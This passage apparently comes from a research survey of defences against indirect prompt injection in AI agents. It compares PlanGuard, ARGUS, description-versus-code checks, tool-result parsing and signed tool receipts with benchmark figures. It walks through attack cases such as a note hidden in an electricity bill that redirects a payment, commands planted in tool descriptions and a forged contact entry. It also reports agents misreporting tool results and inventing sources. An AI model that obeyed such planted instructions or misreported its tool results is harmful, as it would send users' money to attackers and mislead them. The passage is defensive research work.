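Exact matching alone stopped every attack, so the intent check only reduced false alarms. The benchmark probably made this easier, because it lists the attackers' tools separately from the users' tools. Exact matching can block an attack that needs a tool outside the plan by checking the tool's name alone. The results therefore give little information about attacks that keep the right tool and change the recipient or the amount.

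Catching those attacks depends on the intent check, which outside text can still reach indirectly. Gong and Deng argue that an attacker would struggle to fit persuasive text into a parameter such as a date or an account number, because the tool would reject the wrong format. But the checking model also receives the agent's reasoning, which has no fixed format and may repeat outside text.

### When the right action depends on what the agent reads

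PlanGuard has a more basic difficulty with a request such as "Pay the bill in the email". The planner can derive the payment step from this request, but not the payee or the amount. Gong and Deng acknowledge that the plan then contains nothing to check those values against.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" leaves nothing open, "Pay the bill in this file" leaves the details open, and "Do all the tasks on my to-do list" leaves even the action open. With a standard attack and no defence, GPT-4o-mini carried out the attacker's instruction in 87.5% of cases for requests like the to-do list, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds.

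Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, three defences that limit an agent's actions, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. One reason is that for many open requests, Progent and DRIFT permit only tools that read data, so the agent can open the to-do list but cannot carry out the tasks on it. When there was no attack, DRIFT lowered the task completion rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for Claude Haiku 4.5, while the other two defences lowered it by at most seven.

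*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built entirely from requests that leave details open. In one example, the user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, and a note hidden in the bill tells the agent to send the same amount to another account as a service charge. A defence that only checks the tool's name allows this second transfer, because the real payment uses the same tool.

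Their own defence, also called ARGUS, traces each detail of an action to the text it came from:

1. It derives limits on the task from the user's request.
2. It labels each passage that the agent reads as usable or suspect. A passage that cites a company policy is suspect unless the agent has retrieved a policy that supports it.
3. Before any action that changes something, it finds the passages that support each detail, such as the payee.
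4. If a detail depends on a suspect passage, it tests whether the usable passages alone would justify the same value.
5. It blocks the action if they would not, or if the action exceeds the limits from the request.

The team compared it with other defences on 40 tasks, each under eight types of attack, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
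|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| ToolFilter (permits only tools that the request needs) | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% |
| DRIFT (checks calls against a plan and a list of parameters) | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% |
| MELON (repeats the run in masked form and compares the tool calls) | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% |

ARGUS stopped most attacks and lost only two of the 40 tasks when there was no attack. But during an attack, the agent completed the user's task slightly less often than it did with no defence. Stopping a payment is usually better than paying the wrong person, but it leaves the user's bill unpaid.

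Much of the protection depends on the labels in step 2. Without them, attack success rose to 25.0%. A language model assigns those labels after reading the untrusted text, so the text can still influence the checker. The method also looks for passages that conflict with the task or lack support, but it may find none if an attacker replaces the whole bill with a consistent forgery. To detect that forgery, the agent would need the electricity company's own record of what the customer owes.

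Even a perfect check of actions would miss some false answers. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes an attack on a summary in which the agent does what the user asked but reports a changed amount. The agent calls the right tools in the right order, so checking the tools' names and order cannot reveal the error.

Ma and colleagues, Narisetty and colleagues, and *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) report tests in which attackers adapt to the defence. In these tests, defences that rely on a language model's judgement have often weakened considerably, while fixed rules in ordinary software have mostly held up better.

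### Checking a tool's description against its code

Some injected instructions arrive before the agent has used any tool. Agents read a short description of each available tool to decide which one to call, and the supplier of a tool can hide commands in that description. The tool's source code is a useful reference for checking the description, because it determines what the tool does.

Song, Dai and Tao (2026), in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, use one language model to summarise what a tool's code does and then compare the summary with the tool's description. If the code only returns the name of the current folder, but the description tells the agent to write that name to a file first, the extra instruction matches nothing in the code. The check can detect this mismatch without establishing whether the command is true.

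The team tested 503 tools, of which 377 had injected descriptions. With Qwen3-14B, the method classified 93.8% of the tools correctly. It misclassified 16 of the tools with injections and 15 of the 126 without. A smaller model that read only the descriptions detected every injection, but it also flagged 91.3% of the tools without injections. Reading the code therefore seems to have helped the method separate ordinary usage instructions from injected ones, although the difference in models may explain part of the gap.

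Most of the false alarms involved code that was described as performing detailed analysis but only simulated it. These mismatches were real, but they were not attacks. Similarly, a badly calibrated camera can cause a mismatch between a roadside unit's messages and a car's sensor data when there is no attack.

False alarms would be a larger problem in a collection with few malicious tools. If 1% of tools had injected descriptions and the error rates stayed the same, about 12 of every 13 alarms would be false. That rate may be acceptable if a person reviews a tool once before installing it, but not if the software silently removes every tool it flags.

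In two of the failed cases, the injected text kept the checking model from returning a valid verdict. Software can handle this safely by rejecting any tool that doesn't receive one. Song and colleagues also assume that the code is trustworthy. A malicious program with an accurate description would pass, and misleading comments in the code might influence the summary. Many tools run on someone else's server, where the user can't inspect the code.

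### Testing whether a result triggers further calls

Tool outputs often contain more text than the agent needs, and an attacker can put instructions in the extra text. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) presents two ways to leave less room for such instructions.

When the agent calls a tool, a language model specifies the data the tool should return, including its format and limits. An email address needs the usual structure, a date may need the form YYYY-MM-DD, and a person's age should be between 0 and 120. The model then extracts the matching data from the output and discards the rest. These limits resemble the lowest level of V2X check.

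This doesn't work when the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarise. In those cases, the software shows the text to a language model and checks whether the model tries to call another tool. If it does, the software rejects the text or has a model remove the words that triggered the call. This test suits instructions better than a comparison of facts does, because it measures the text's effect on a model instead of its truth.

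The team combined the two parts in both orders and tested them with three models. Under the strongest attack they tried, attack success rates fell from between 22% and 30% to at most 0.5%. When there was no attack, Qwen3-32B completed 84% of tasks without the defence but only 45% or 37% with it, depending on the order. Sometimes the model mistook normal content for a trigger and removed information that the task required.

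Yu and colleagues also describe an attack that their method cannot catch. A user asks an agent to send a payment to Doctor John, and a false contact entry gives the attacker's email address. The address has a valid format and triggers no unexpected tool call. Unlike an injected command, the entry contains a factual claim, which a separate record from the doctor's office could show to be false.

### AI tasks with an outside reference

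For some tasks, an agent can get evidence independent of the text it is checking, but each kind of evidence settles only part of the question.

| Reference | What it can confirm | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | The program gives the required results in the tests | Other inputs, and actions that the tests do not cover |
| Querying the original database | The record contains this value now | Whether someone entered the right value |
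| Reading raw logs | The system recorded this event | Events that it failed to record, or log entries that someone changed |
| Checking a formal proof | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement expresses the intended question |

Tests are especially useful for code because they measure behaviour directly. A test can show whether a program returns the right total, even if its documentation is wrong. But in the experiments by Mavali and colleagues, agents often passed the tests and also carried out the irrelevant instruction. The tests checked only whether the computer ended in the required state, so they missed the extra action. To catch it, a second check would have to list every file the agent changed.

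The question about a chief executive can become much easier if the agent checks an official company register, where each entry has a date and a responsible author, instead of counting web pages. The register may still be a few days behind a change. Raw logs worked well as a reference for the intrusion detectors, but an attacker who could change the traffic itself could have defeated that check too.

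Formal proof gives the strongest confirmation of the four. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step against fixed rules, so persuasive wording cannot affect it. It needs no noise model or threshold, because each step is either valid or invalid. The remaining risk is in translating the question into formal terms. If someone asks whether a traffic controller can ever show conflicting green lights, a proof about a simplified model of the controller may be correct and still miss a wiring fault.

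Agents can also misreport the results of tools that worked correctly. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a way to detect this. The software that runs the tools creates a signed receipt for each call, with the tool's name, the number of results and the main facts returned. The language model has no access to the signing key. If the agent reports five emails and the receipt lists three, the software flags the claim.

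Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated responses, 1,200 of which contained deliberate errors. It detected 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses. It found 94.2% of references to tool calls that had never happened. For web tasks where the software had no receipts, fetching the cited pages again exposed 78.4% of invented sources. Repeating a calculation can confirm the arithmetic, but not the numbers that went into it.

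### What signed provenance can establish

Receipts have the same limit as signed V2X messages, because a receipt's signature remains valid even when the tool returns false data. Of the claims that Basu's system marked as fully verified, 98.7% were correct, and most of the others were wrong because the tool's output was wrong. That percentage would depend on the tools, so it does not apply to an agent that uses unreliable ones.

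Signed provenance, which records where a piece of content came from and whether anyone changed it, has the same limit for facts. A newspaper can sign an article that contains a mistake. Knowing the source is more useful for instructions, which are neither true nor false, because it helps establish whether the sender had the authority to give them. If an agent is allowed to accept payment requests only from the finance department, a valid signature from that department is relevant evidence, and a persuasive email without one should not trigger a payment.

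The agent also has to enforce rules about what each sender may request, like the permissions in V2X certificates. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the labels can be wrong. Most systems treat everything the user enters as trusted, so if a user pastes in a web page with a hidden command, the command receives the user's authority. In one system, content also counts as trusted if someone forgets to label it. If an attacker takes over the finance department's account, the signature on a fraudulent request will still be valid.
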